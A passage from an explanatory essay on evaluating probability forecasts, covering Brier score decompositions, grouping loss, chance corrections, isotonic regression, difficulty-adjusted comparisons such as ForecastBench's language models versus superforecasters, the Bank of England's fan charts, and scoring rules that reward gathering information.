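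Real forecasters also revise for bad reasons. Someone who swings between 40% and 60% with every rumour would seem to be learning a great deal, though their score might never improve. Once the outcomes are known, the evaluator should therefore check whether the scores improved by as much as the revisions imply.

If Ben's forecasts were better in the morning than the evening before, he may have missed evidence that evening, or the evidence may not have existed until morning. A rival's forecasts from the same evening can help show which. If they were already as good as Ben's morning forecasts, the information was available and Ben lacked it.

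### Different frequencies behind the same forecast

An evaluator without a second forecaster can look for differences among cases that have the same forecast. Perez-Lebel and colleagues imagine a calibrated program that gives a group of patients a 60% chance of cancer. All of the patients in one half of the group might have cancer, compared with only 20% in the other half. The forecast would then be too low for the first half and too high for the second, but the errors would cancel out across the whole group.

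Grouping loss is the loss from lumping such cases together. Under the Brier score, it is the average squared difference between the ideal forecast for each case and the frequency of the event among all cases with the same report. The expected score is the sum of the grouping loss, the calibration term and unavoidable chance. For an honest, ideal forecaster such as Ben, the grouping loss equals the information gap. If he always says 50%, the grouping loss rises from 0.12 to 0.16, and the extra 0.04 comes from the information he conceals.

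Nobody knows the ideal forecast for each case, but an evaluator can measure part of the grouping loss by dividing the cases with the same forecast into regions by some recorded feature and comparing how often the event happens in each. The variance between the regions can't exceed the grouping loss. For example, if an evaluator sorts Ann's days by the reading on Ben's instrument, it rains on 70% of the days in one half and 30% in the other. The variance between the halves is 0.04, which accounts for part of her grouping loss of 0.16.

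Regions can also differ by luck. If an evaluator split 100 of Ann's days at random into ten groups of ten, the variance between the groups' frequencies would be about 0.0225 on average, even though the split has nothing to do with the weather. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of this effect. They also choose the regions using half of the data and measure the frequencies in the other half, because using the same outcomes for both would exaggerate the differences.

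Rounding requires another correction. An evaluator who treats every report from 50% to 100% as 75% discards distinctions that the forecaster made, and would then count them as information the forecaster lacked. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate this effect from a smooth calibration curve and subtract it too. In simulations with a known grouping loss, the corrected estimate came close to the true value when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

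They then tested 15 image-recognition programs on 30,000 pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. Most of the programs had a substantial grouping loss, and recalibration didn't remove it. One recalibrated program, ConvNeXt Tiny, was still strongly overconfident about some pictures and underconfident about others. The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. A language model that sorted questions by topic also had grouping loss on five new topics but showed no sign of it on the five it had trained on. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the method to language models' confidence in their own answers.

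The method gives only a lower bound, so it can reveal missing information but can't show that none is missing. The result also depends on which features the evaluator has recorded. The grouping loss is the same whether the forecaster couldn't see the feature that separates the regions or could see it but misused or concealed the evidence.

### Two outcomes for one forecast

We can't tell ignorance from chance using Ann's record because it has only one outcome for each day. A second outcome with the same probability would be enough. Suppose a neighbouring town always has the same type of day as Ann's, but given the type, rain in one town doesn't affect the chance of rain in the other. On wet-type days it rains in both towns with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and on dry-type days with probability 0.1² = 0.01. Over the year, it rains in both on 41% of days. If every day had a 50% chance of rain in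 each town, it would rain in both on only 25% of days.

The difference, 0.16, is Ann's information gap. In general, among cases with the same report,

frequency of both events = (frequency of one event)² + variance of the true probabilities,

and under the Brier score this variance is the grouping loss. On days when Ben says 70%, it rains in both towns 61% of the time, which exceeds 0.7² by his gap of 0.12. The evaluator doesn't need a better forecaster or any recorded features.

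With pairs, an evaluator can also check a second-order forecast. Ann might say that the chance of rain is either 10% or 90%, and that she considers these equally likely. Someone in the unpredictable town would say that the chance is exactly 50%. Both forecasts are calibrated in the ordinary sense. Higher-order calibration also requires that, among all cases with the same second-order forecast, the true chances vary as forecast. If Ann's forecast meets this requirement, the evaluator can calculate from it both parts of her expected score, 0.09 from chance and 0.16 from her ignorance.

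With two outcomes per case, we can test only the average and variance of the stated chances. Testing finer features, such as whether their distribution is skewed, takes at least three outcomes per case.

Most events, such as elections, happen only once, so there is no second outcome to use. Perez-Lebel and colleagues mention medical data with several labels per case as an exception, but two doctors who trained together may make the same mistakes. Shared causes also distort the estimate for rain. If every storm brought rain to both towns or neither, it would rain in both on 50% of days, and the formula would give Ann a gap of 0.25. That gap would be right only if the storms counted as something a forecaster could have known about.

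### Bias, information and noise

With single outcomes, an evaluator can try to make up for the missing data with a statistical model. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built one for the tournament in which the Good Judgment Project competed. In their example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice while others forecast the chance of two heads, which is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation reflects information. Someone who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one says 50% or 0% at random, which is noise.

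The full model assumes that all the evidence for and against an event, including evidence that hasn't yet appeared, adds up to a hidden total. The event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster has an impression of this total, and the model treats both as normally distributed. Bias is the average difference between the impression and the total. Information is the covariance between the two, from 0 for no information to 1 for complete information, and noise is the rest of the variance in the impression.

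Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to pairs of groups that had answered the same questions. They then calculated how much the expected Brier score would improve if one group's bias, information or noise changed to the other's. Each improvement depends on the order of the changes, so they averaged over all six orders. These are the improvements for forecasts made 30 days before the result, as percentages of the first group's expected score.

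| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

On the 140 questions in the last comparison, the untrained forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.19 and the superforecasters 0.08. Less noise accounts for about half of the estimated improvement, and more information for about a sixth. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters succeed more through discipline than by interpreting the news unusually well. The shares vary with time, however. Sixty days before the result, superforecasters had hardly more information than trained teams, but their advantage was clearer near the end.

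These shares depend on the assumption that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Satopää and colleagues explain that they need this assumption because a forecaster who knew about the noise would correct for it, making the forecasts look exactly like those of someone with less information and no noise.

In the coin example, information is the covariance between forecast and outcome, and noise is the remaining variance of the forecast. Ben and Carl read the same instrument, but by these measures Carl has 0.08 of information and 0.08 of noise, while Ben has 0.04 of information and no noise. Turning Carl into Ben would count as a loss of information and a larger gain from less noise, even though Ben differs only in trusting the readings less.

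The model also doesn't separate missing information from chance. It defines full information as knowing everything relevant, including what hasn't happened yet, so a perfect forecaster has a Brier score of zero. The superforecasters' information was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is full information. This figure doesn't show how much of the remaining 0.40 they could have found out a month in advance.

The model also doesn't fit the scores closely. Its formula and estimates imply Brier scores of about 0.25 for the untrained group and 0.13 for the superforecasters, both about 0.05 worse than the actual averages. The shares describe the difference between the groups, which the model gets roughly right, but the mismatch is a reason to treat the shares as approximate.

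Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term might pick up systematic effects that the model leaves out. In their simulations, the method still recovered the true values reasonably well when the data moderately violated its assumptions of normal distributions and independent events. On new data from the tournament, including noise and bias improved the model's predictions, but allowing for differences in information had little effect.

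The model can also misclassify strategy as error. In the last ten days before a result, superforecasters seemed slightly more biased than ordinary teams, with forecasts too close to 0%. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were gambling to finish first.

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues apply the model to combined forecasts and find that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets and more complex methods also reduce bias and extract more information. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses the same statistical model to compare versions of a language model trained with different scoring rules. The version trained on the Brier score had the largest estimated gain from information, but again the parts add up to the improvement that the statistical model implies, not the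 observed improvement.

### Swapping the evidence and the reader

Researchers can separate evidence from reporting by experiment when the forecasters are language models, because they can give each one exactly the same articles. Ye and colleagues did this with AlphaBet and GLM-4.5-Air, the untrained model they started from. The test covered 797 forecasts, made on different dates for the 230 events from March to May 2026.

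For each forecast, they saved four sets of evidence collected by the untrained model and four collected by AlphaBet. Each set contained the search results and the text of any articles the model had opened, but none of its search terms, reasoning, calculations or predictions. The untrained model, AlphaBet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then each read every set and made four forecasts from it, without being able to search for more. That gave 12,752 forecasts for each combination of reader and evidence source. All four models also forecast from the question alone.

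| Reader | Untrained model's evidence | AlphaBet's evidence | Question alone | Gain from AlphaBet's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 | 0.012 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 | 0.016 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 | 0.014 |

The figures are again multi-outcome Brier scores. AlphaBet's evidence improved every reader's score, by 0.011 to 0.016. The gains for the two outside models suggest that AlphaBet had found articles that were more useful in general, not just better suited to its own way of reading. Replacing the untrained reader with AlphaBet, with the same evidence, improved the score by 0.058 to 0.060, about four times as much. All of these gains were statistically significant.

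AlphaBet also scored 0.035 better when it saw only the question. More than half of its advantage with the articles may therefore come from better starting probabilities, and the rest from using the articles better.

That 0.035 is hard to classify as information or reporting. AlphaBet had trained on more than a thousand events from August 2025 to February 2026, and may have learned, for example, how often certain kinds of question end in "no". Such a base rate is information even if the model learned it in training instead of from an article, but the comparison counts it as reporting. Similarly, when GPT-5.6 Terra outperforms the others on identical articles, it may have more information about recent events, because its general knowledge extends to February 2026.

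The gain from evidence compares two searchers with each other rather than with everything in the archive, so it doesn't measure either model's information gap. If both missed the same crucial article, swapping their articles wouldn't reveal it. The gain also depends on the readers, since an ideal reader might have got much more out of AlphaBet's articles, or found the two collections equally useful. The archive contained only English-language news, so neither searcher could find evidence from other sources.

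The swaps also leave part of AlphaBet's improvement unexplained. When each model did its own searching, the untrained one scored 0.731 and AlphaBet 0.626, a difference of 0.105. When each reread its own evidence, the difference was only 0.074, mainly because the untrained model did better without the work of searching. The scoring may have contributed, because an unusable answer received the worst possible score of 2 in the main test, whereas in the swap experiment Ye and colleagues replaced it with equal probabilities for all outcomes.

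## Measuring the parts in a real forecasting record

The formulas for splitting a score into parts describe averages over an infinitely long record. A real record is finite, so chance makes the observed frequencies differ from the underlying probabilities. This can make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated and an uninformed one look informed.

### What chance adds to the estimates

The usual method is to group forecasts with similar reports and use the frequency of rain in each group as an estimate of q. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster has made 200 forecasts, 20 in each of ten groups. In a group where the chance of rain is p, the average squared difference between p and the frequency of rain over 20 days is p(1 − p)/20. If p(1 − p) averages 0.2 across the groups, the estimated calibration term will average 0.2/20 = 0.01, although the true value is zero.

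These chance errors also push the groups' frequencies further apart, which inflates the estimate of resolution. If the base rate is 50%, the true resolution is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, but the estimate averages about 0.059. A forecaster who knew nothing and picked one of ten probabilities at random each day would appear to have a resolution of about 0.011, more than a quarter of Ben's 0.04.

Splitting the same 200 forecasts into 20 groups of ten would double the error in the calibration term. The total wouldn't show this, because the errors in the three terms cancel and the terms still add up to the actual average score. The errors don't cancel in the best score after relabelling, which is uncertainty minus resolution. Here the estimate averages 0.19, while the true value is 0.20. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns about this over-optimism and recommends better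 estimators for both the Brier and the logarithmic score.

### Subtracting the effect of chance

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, prove that no method of splitting the score can remove these errors completely, but they offer one that reduces them. For a group of n forecasts in which the event happened with frequency f, the quantity

f(1 − f)/(n − 1)

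estimates the squared error due to chance. The evaluator subtracts it from the squared difference between report and frequency, then averages over the groups as before. Suppose rain fell on 12 of the 20 days with a 70% forecast. The squared difference is 0.1² = 0.01, and the allowance for chance is 0.6 × 0.4/19 = 0.013. A gap of ten percentage points in a group of 20 is therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

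To correct resolution, the evaluator subtracts the same allowance and adds b(1 − b)/(N − 1), where b is the observed base rate and N is the total number of forecasts. The evaluator also adds this second amount to uncertainty. A corrected calibration term can fall below zero, which is impossible for the true value. A negative result means that the evaluator has found no miscalibration.

The correction removes most of the average error but very little of the random variation between records. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated 100 records of 250 forecasts each. The forecasts were correct except that the forecaster announced 100% whenever the chance was 55%, so the true calibration term was 0.034. The usual estimate was too high by an average of 0.003, and the corrected one was too low by 0.001. Both estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.012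 across records, four times the average error that the correction was meant to fix. An evaluator therefore needs an interval around each term as well as a corrected value.

Siegert gives a formula for such intervals and applies it to ten years of daily forecasts for Dresden. A simple statistical model gave the chance that the next day's maximum temperature would be more than 5°C above normal for the season. The correction roughly halved the calibration term, from 0.0009 to 0.0004, with a standard error of about 0.0005, so the forecasts showed no clear miscalibration. Resolution was 0.054, with a standard error of 0.003, so the forecasts clearly contained information. The formula assumes that days are independent, but warm days tend to follow warm days, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

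Siegert used ten groups, each covering a tenth of the probability scale. Reports within a group differed, so the three terms added up to 0.0875 instead of the actual score of 0.0868. The difference is small, but the choice of groups can matter far more in a short record.

### Letting the data choose the groups

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows how much the number of groups can matter, using 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger. The paper plots the frequency of rain against the forecast probability, with the forecasts divided into nine, ten and then eleven equal groups. The three plots look drastically different, although the forecasts and the weather are the same.

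They solve this by relabelling the reports under one constraint, that a higher report never gets a lower relabelled probability. This method is called isotonic regression and has a simple procedure.

1. Sort the forecasts from the lowest report to the highest, and give each report the frequency of the event on the occasions when the forecaster made it.
2. Wherever a frequency is lower than the one before it, merge the two groups and use their joint frequency.
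3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall.

Suppose a forecaster reports 10%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% on six days, and it rains on the second, fifth and sixth. The frequencies start as 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The frequency drops from the second day to the third, so we merge those two days and give both their average, 1/2. The fourth day's frequency is below 1/2, so we merge it too, and all three days get 1/3. The relabelled forecasts are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

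The evaluator then scores three sets of forecasts on the same days. The original reports score 0.178, the relabelled ones 0.111 and the base rate 0.25. The calibration term is 0.178 − 0.111 = 0.067, and the resolution term is 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139. The terms always add up exactly, neither can be negative, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose groups. No other relabelling that obeys the constraint scores better on the same data under any proper rule. In simulations where Dimitriadis and colleagues knew the true probabilities, this method was more accurate than grouping at every sample size they tried.

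The constraint is reasonable for most forecasters, but it can hide information. If Dora reversed her scale, the procedure would merge all her forecasts at 50% and give her a resolution of zero, whereas Murphy's formula would still give 0.16.

The results for Niamey, from July to September 2016, resemble the running example.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
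| European weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| European model, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Reference forecast from past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Statistical model using local data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

Uncertainty was 0.244, so the European model did worse than someone who gave the base rate every day. Like Carl's, however, its forecasts were informative but too extreme. When it gave a probability between 40% and 81%, it rained 48% of the time. Relabelling would have improved its score to 0.200.

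The score of 0.200 is too optimistic, because the relabelling was based on the same 86 outcomes it was scored on. The meteorologists' own statistical correction scored a worse 0.232. That correction used a different method, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to expect correction to achieve 0.200 on new forecasts.

Even with isotonic regression, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will almost always get a calibration term above zero by chance. To see how large a term chance could produce, the evaluator can assume that every report is correct and simulate outcomes with those probabilities many times, repeating the whole procedure each time. If the actual term is larger than in 95% of the simulations, chance is an unlikely explanation. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same kind of simulation to draw a band around the line of perfect calibration. Both simulations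 assume that the forecasts are independent, or at least that their order doesn't matter.

### Comparing forecasters with their own expectations

A quicker check needs no groups or relabelling. A forecaster who believes a report r expects a Brier score of r(1 − r), so the average of r(1 − r) over the record is the score they should expect from their own reports. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay by a Metaculus employee, proposes comparing this figure with the actual score. Since x is 0 or 1, the difference for one forecast is

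(r − x)² − r(1 − r) = (x − r)(1 − 2r).

If the event happens with frequency q when the report is r, the average difference is (q − r)(1 − 2r). It is positive when the report is more extreme than the frequency justifies, and negative when the report is too close to 50%.

Carl expects an average score of 0.09 and gets 0.25. If his reports were correct, the difference between his actual and expected scores on a single day would have a standard deviation of 0.24. His expected excess of 0.16 equals two standard errors after nine days, so the evaluator can detect strong overconfidence with this check long before they could estimate a reliable calibration curve.

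A difference too large for chance shows that the reported probabilities are wrong, but not whether the forecaster is mistaken or misreporting.

Agreement between the expected and actual scores shows much less. Ann expects 0.25 and gets 0.25, as would anyone who always says 50%, even if it rains every day. Gaps between the two scores can also cancel across forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says 80% when the chance of rain is 70%, and 20% equally often when it is 10%. They overstate the chance of rain every day, but their expected and actual scores both average 0.16. The essay acknowledges that the difference between the two scores is not a proper score and that saying 50% every time would make it zero.

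The essay also describes a hypothetical oracle with a Brier score of 0.085 and concludes that its questions must have been fairly easy, because even an ideal forecaster could only score that well if the true probabilities were near 9% or 91%. But those probabilities depend on what the forecaster can see. Dora, for example, scores 0.09 on the same days on which Ben scores 0.21.

### Scores from different questions

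Raw scores are hard to compare when forecasters answer different questions. One common solution is a skill score, which measures the improvement on the base rate:

skill = 1 − (Brier score)/(b(1 − b)).

Dividing by b(1 − b) also makes the penalty for a given error depend on the base rate. An error of ten percentage points always adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, but it lowers skill by 0.04 in a town where it rains on half of all days and by 0.11 where it rains on one day in ten. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events and base rates.

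He also points out that a skill score can be improper if the evaluator calculates the base rate, b, from the events being scored. Suppose it has rained on one of the first nine days, and a forecaster believes that rain on the tenth day is 50% likely. If it rains, b will be 0.2 and b(1 − b) will be 0.16. If it stays dry, b will be 0.1 and b(1 − b) will be 0.09. The same error therefore lowers the skill score more on a dry day, and the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 36%.

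Combining records from different places creates false skill. Imagine one town where it rains on 10% of days and another where it rains on 90%. Someone who knows only these two figures, and forecasts them every day, has no skill in either town. If an evaluator pools the records, the base rate becomes 50% and the same forecasts have a skill of 64%.

Difficulty adjustment is meant to correct for the difficulty of individual questions instead. In the simplest version, the evaluator subtracts a reference forecaster's score on each question. A forecaster who scores 0.18 on questions where the reference scored 0.20 then ranks above one who scores 0.06 where the reference scored 0.05. *Beyond Brier* points out that if everyone has answered the same questions, the subtraction changes every average by the same amount and doesn't affect the ranking.

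Without a single reference, the evaluator can fit a model that treats each score as the sum of the question's difficulty and the forecaster's usual level. Suppose Ann has answered every question, but Ben and Dora have answered none in common. If Ben beat Ann by 0.04 on his questions and Dora beat her by 0.16 on hers, the model would put Dora 0.12 ahead of Ben. This assumes that each would have the same advantage over Ann on the other's questions, which may be false if, for example, one knows a lot about elections and the other about share prices.

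### People and language models on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, relies heavily on this kind of adjustment. It compares language models with superforecasters on two types of question. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. Dataset questions come from regularly updated series, such as share prices and economic statistics. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the models now answer different questions.

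According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the test's code, the main leaderboard measures the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A program that copied the price would therefore get an adjusted score of exactly zero before rescaling. The superforecasters were 0.017 better than the price, but on only 57 resolved questions. Together, those questions count as much towards their overall score as their 521 dataset questions, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question.

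A formula from MacKay helps estimate how much of this difference could be luck. If two forecasters' reports typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference between their average Brier scores over N independent questions is at most δ/√N. If the superforecasters typically differed from the market by ten percentage points, that limit would be 0.1/√57 ≈ 0.013, not much less than their advantage.

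In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters still led every model, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081. By July 2026, that lead had nearly disappeared. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that submissions from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. Cassi AI's system, which combines several language models and searches for current information, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

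The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for the other two companies' submissions. If a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as Cassi AI's would arise by chance about 41% of the time. This result is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it, since a short or noisy record could hide a real difference. The institute says the results fit equal accuracy better than superior accuracy, and that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

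Good Judgment, which has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the systems keep improving while the human record they compete with stays fixed. In its article *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a forecaster adds that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. That possibility is a good reason to discount a single narrow lead, but luck explains less when several companies' systems reach similar scores.

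Scores from a head-to-head contest need no adjustment because all the contestants answer the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports such contests on Metaculus between professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points on the Peer score, with a 95% interval from 11 to 29. That result is too old to contradict ForecastBench's figures for July 2026, but it is an example of a clear difference on shared questions.

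Like Ann and Carl, the models and the superforecasters could tie in the overall score without knowing equally much.

### The Bank of England's inflation and growth forecasts

The Bank of England's forecasts show how much calibration and resolution can differ in practice. Since 1993 the Bank has published fan charts, which show the range of possible inflation as bands that widen into the future. It added charts for economic growth in 1997. In *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts*, Galbraith and van Norden (2009) used the probability curves behind the charts to calculate forecasts for two yes-or-no questions, whether inflation would stay at or below the Bank's target and whether annual growth would be below 2.5%.

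They examined all forecasts up to the second quarter of 2008, for the current quarter and each of the next eight. They estimated a smooth curve of how often the event followed each probability, giving most weight to forecasts close to that probability, instead of sorting the forecasts into groups. They also divided resolution by uncertainty, so that 1 means perfect foresight and 0 means no ability to distinguish one quarter from another. These are their results for the forecasts that assumed constant interest rates.

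| Quarters ahead | Inflation: calibration term | Inflation: scaled resolution | Growth: calibration term | Growth: scaled resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.066 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.50 | 0.107 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.22 | 0.151 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.13 | 0.069 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.02 |

The inflation forecasts for the current quarter failed a statistical test of calibration, while those for two years ahead passed easily, with a p-value of 0.96. An evaluator who looked only at calibration would prefer the two-year forecasts, although they had almost no resolution. The current-quarter forecasts were slightly miscalibrated but had a great deal of resolution. Relabelling might improve them a little, but it could not improve the two-year forecasts, which needed better information, if any existed.

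The contrast was weaker for the forecasts that assumed interest rates would follow market expectations. The two-year-ahead inflation forecasts in this set failed the calibration test but still had a scaled resolution of 0.13.

The growth forecasts had larger calibration terms and much less resolution. When they gave a high probability of growth below 2.5%, growth was seldom that low. But there were at most 44 quarterly forecasts, and chance could easily produce scaled resolutions of 0.1 or more in a record that short. Galbraith and van Norden usually could not rule out zero resolution for growth, but they could for inflation at nearly every horizon. Their tests allowed for the fact that forecasts for overlapping periods tend to be wrong together.

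They left open whether anyone could have known more about growth at longer horizons. Pohle later examined other parts of the Bank's probability curves and also found that its inflation forecasts contained much more information than its growth forecasts. A simple statistical model based on past growth sometimes beat the Bank's growth forecasts, so at least part of their error was avoidable. The Bank's inflation forecasts clearly beat the comparable models.

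### An order of work

An evaluator who starts by splitting the score into its parts may spend weeks correcting the probability scale of a forecaster who is exaggerating to earn a bonus. The steps below rule out the simpler explanations first.

1. Check the incentives. Find out what the forecasters gain besides a good expected score, including prizes for rank and any stake in the event. A proper score isn't enough if the employer pays a bonus only when the average passes a threshold, because, as MacKay notes, that payment is improper. The remedy is to change the payment and collect new forecasts, since the old reports may not be what the forecasters believed.

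2. Fix the question set. Compare forecasters on the same questions, with forecasts made at the same time, and decide beforehand how to treat missing answers. If they answered different questions, adjust for difficulty and look for any overlap that could test the adjustment. A lead that disappears on shared questions calls for a fairer comparison, not for retraining the losers.

3. Score the forecasts with a strictly proper rule, alongside the base rate and the forecaster's own expected score. A score worse than the base rate means that users would be better off with the base rate for now. It doesn't mean that the forecaster knows nothing, as the European model shows.

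4. Split the score and put an interval around each part. A calibration term beyond the range of chance is a reason to try relabelling. If resolution is low and its interval is narrow, relabelling won't help, and the forecaster needs to use more evidence or to stop concealing it. If the intervals are wide, the only justified remedy is a longer record.

5. Relabel and rescore on questions that played no part in the relabelling. For the perfectly calibrated forecaster with 200 forecasts in ten groups, relabelling seems to improve the score from 0.20 to 0.19. On new questions, the same relabelling would worsen it to 0.21, because it has copied the chance errors in the first 200 outcomes. If the new score does improve, publish the corrected probabilities and give the forecaster feedback. Otherwise, leave the scale alone.

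6. Compare the relabelled forecasts with those of a better-informed forecaster, relabelled in the same way. If the comparator still does better, and used only evidence that was available to both, the remedy is to give the forecaster that evidence or combine the two forecasts. If the comparator does no better, the evaluator has not shown that any information was missing, and more spending on data would be a gamble.

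7. Only then name the fault. The record can show that a forecaster's scale is wrong or that the reports lack information. Before calling the forecaster dishonest, the evaluator also needs evidence of motive, such as reports that change when a bonus ends. Without it, correcting the scale is justified but disciplining the forecaster is not.

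## Paying forecasters to become better informed

A forecaster may be uninformed because she decided that getting more information wasn't worth the money or effort. Ann could buy a barometer, or get up early to look at the sky. A strictly proper score makes it best for her to report what she believes whether or not she does either, but it may not reward her enough to make them worthwhile.

### What a signal is worth

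Suppose Ann's employer pays her b × (1 − her Brier score) pounds each day, and a signal about the weather costs c pounds a day. She doesn't know beforehand what the signal will indicate, so she must average over the possible readings. The expected improvement in her score is the average squared change in her belief, which is the variance of her updated belief. As before, that is 0.04 for Ben's instrument and 0.16 for Dora's knowledge.

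Ann buys Dora's signal only if the 0.16b it earns her exceeds its cost, c. If the signal costs £10 a day, b must be more than £62.50. If b is £50, the signal would earn her only £8 a day, so she chooses to stay uninformed and keeps forecasting 50%, which is still honest and perfectly calibrated.

Evidence Ann already has can make further evidence less attractive to her. Once she has Ben's instrument, Dora's signal adds only 0.12. With b at £70, Ann would pay £10 for Dora's signal if she had no other evidence, but not if she had already been given the instrument.

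Ann also has to judge a signal before using it. If she trusted Ben's instrument as much as Carl does, she would expect it to improve her score by 0.16 and would pay up to £8 a day for it when b is £50. Her actual average score, however, would stay at 0.25.

Under any strictly proper rule, the value of a signal is the average divergence between the updated belief and the old one. Any signal that can change the belief therefore has positive value, though it may cost more than it is worth. Under the logarithmic score, Ben's instrument is worth 0.082 and Dora's knowledge is worth 0.368.

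### Choosing how much to learn

Forecasters can often choose how much evidence to collect. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, believes that Kent Osband was the first to treat scoring rules as a way to make forecasters look for information. In Osband's 1989 model, a forecaster can refine a forecast at a constant cost per unit of precision (one divided by the variance of the error). If each unit of squared error costs the forecaster b and each unit of precision costs k, the forecaster does best by choosing a precision of √(b/k). The employer must therefore quadruple the penalty b to double the precision.

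Robert Clemen's *Incentive Contracts and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2002) treats the score as a contract between an employer and an expert. Clemen's expert decides how many samples to collect before seeing any of them, according to Liu and Saona's *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026).

Suppose, for example, that an expert with such a contract must forecast one toss of a coin and considers every bias equally likely. Under the Brier score, the nth practice toss improves the expected score by 1/(6(n + 1)(n + 2)). The first toss improves it by 0.028 and the tenth by only 0.0013. If b is £100 and each practice toss costs 10p, the expert should take 11. Quadrupling b to £400 roughly doubles that, to 24.

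### Why a kinked rule buys more effort

An employer can always get more effort by raising b, so a fair comparison of rules needs a limit on payments. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) require every payment to lie between 0 and 1. Their forecaster decides only whether to look at the evidence, and they ask which proper rule makes looking most rewarding.

When the base rate is 50%, one of the best rules pays 1 if the report is on the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise. Ann can only guess, so she expects 0.5. She would expect 0.7 with Ben's instrument and 0.9 with Dora's knowledge. These gains of 0.2 and 0.4 compare with 0.04 and 0.16 under the Brier payment, which also runs from 0 to 1. To persuade Ann to spend £10 on Dora's signal, the employer needs a maximum payment of just over £25 under this rule, instead of £62.50. The average payment falls from about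 £57 to £22.50.

The side-naming rule does better because it rewards the size of the change in belief, whereas the Brier score rewards the square of that change. A signal that moves Ann five percentage points either way raises her expected payment by 0.05 under the side-naming rule and by 0.0025 under the Brier score. If we graph the payment an honest forecaster expects at each belief, the Brier score gives a smooth bowl that is nearly flat at 50%, where Ann starts, and the side-naming rule gives a V with its point at 50%.

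Li and colleagues prove that a V with its point at the base rate is always optimal in their model. Any bowl-shaped curve can be replaced by two straight lines running from its value at the base rate to its two ends. The lines never lie below the curve, so a forecaster who updates to any other belief earns at least as much as before, and one who stays at the base rate earns the same. The payments still fit within the limits.

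If rain falls on 20% of days, the point where the bet switches must move to 20%. The rule can pay 1 for rain to anyone who reports 20% or more, and 0.25 for a dry day to anyone who reports less. Someone who knows only the base rate expects 0.2 from either bet. A signal that moves them to 35% or 5% raises this to 0.294 on average, a gain of 0.094. If the point stayed at 50%, the same signal would not raise the expected payment, because the forecaster would bet on a dry day after either signal.

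The employer must therefore know the base rate, though not how good the signal is. With the Brier score, the employer doesn't need to know the base rate either. If the best rule would give a gain of g, the Brier score gives at least g². Ben's instrument and Dora's knowledge both give exactly this minimum, since 0.04 is 0.2² and 0.16 is 0.4². When the gains are small, no other rule chosen without knowing the base rate can guarantee very much more. If g is 0.01, the Brier score guarantees 0.0001, and no such rule can guarantee more than about 0.0009.

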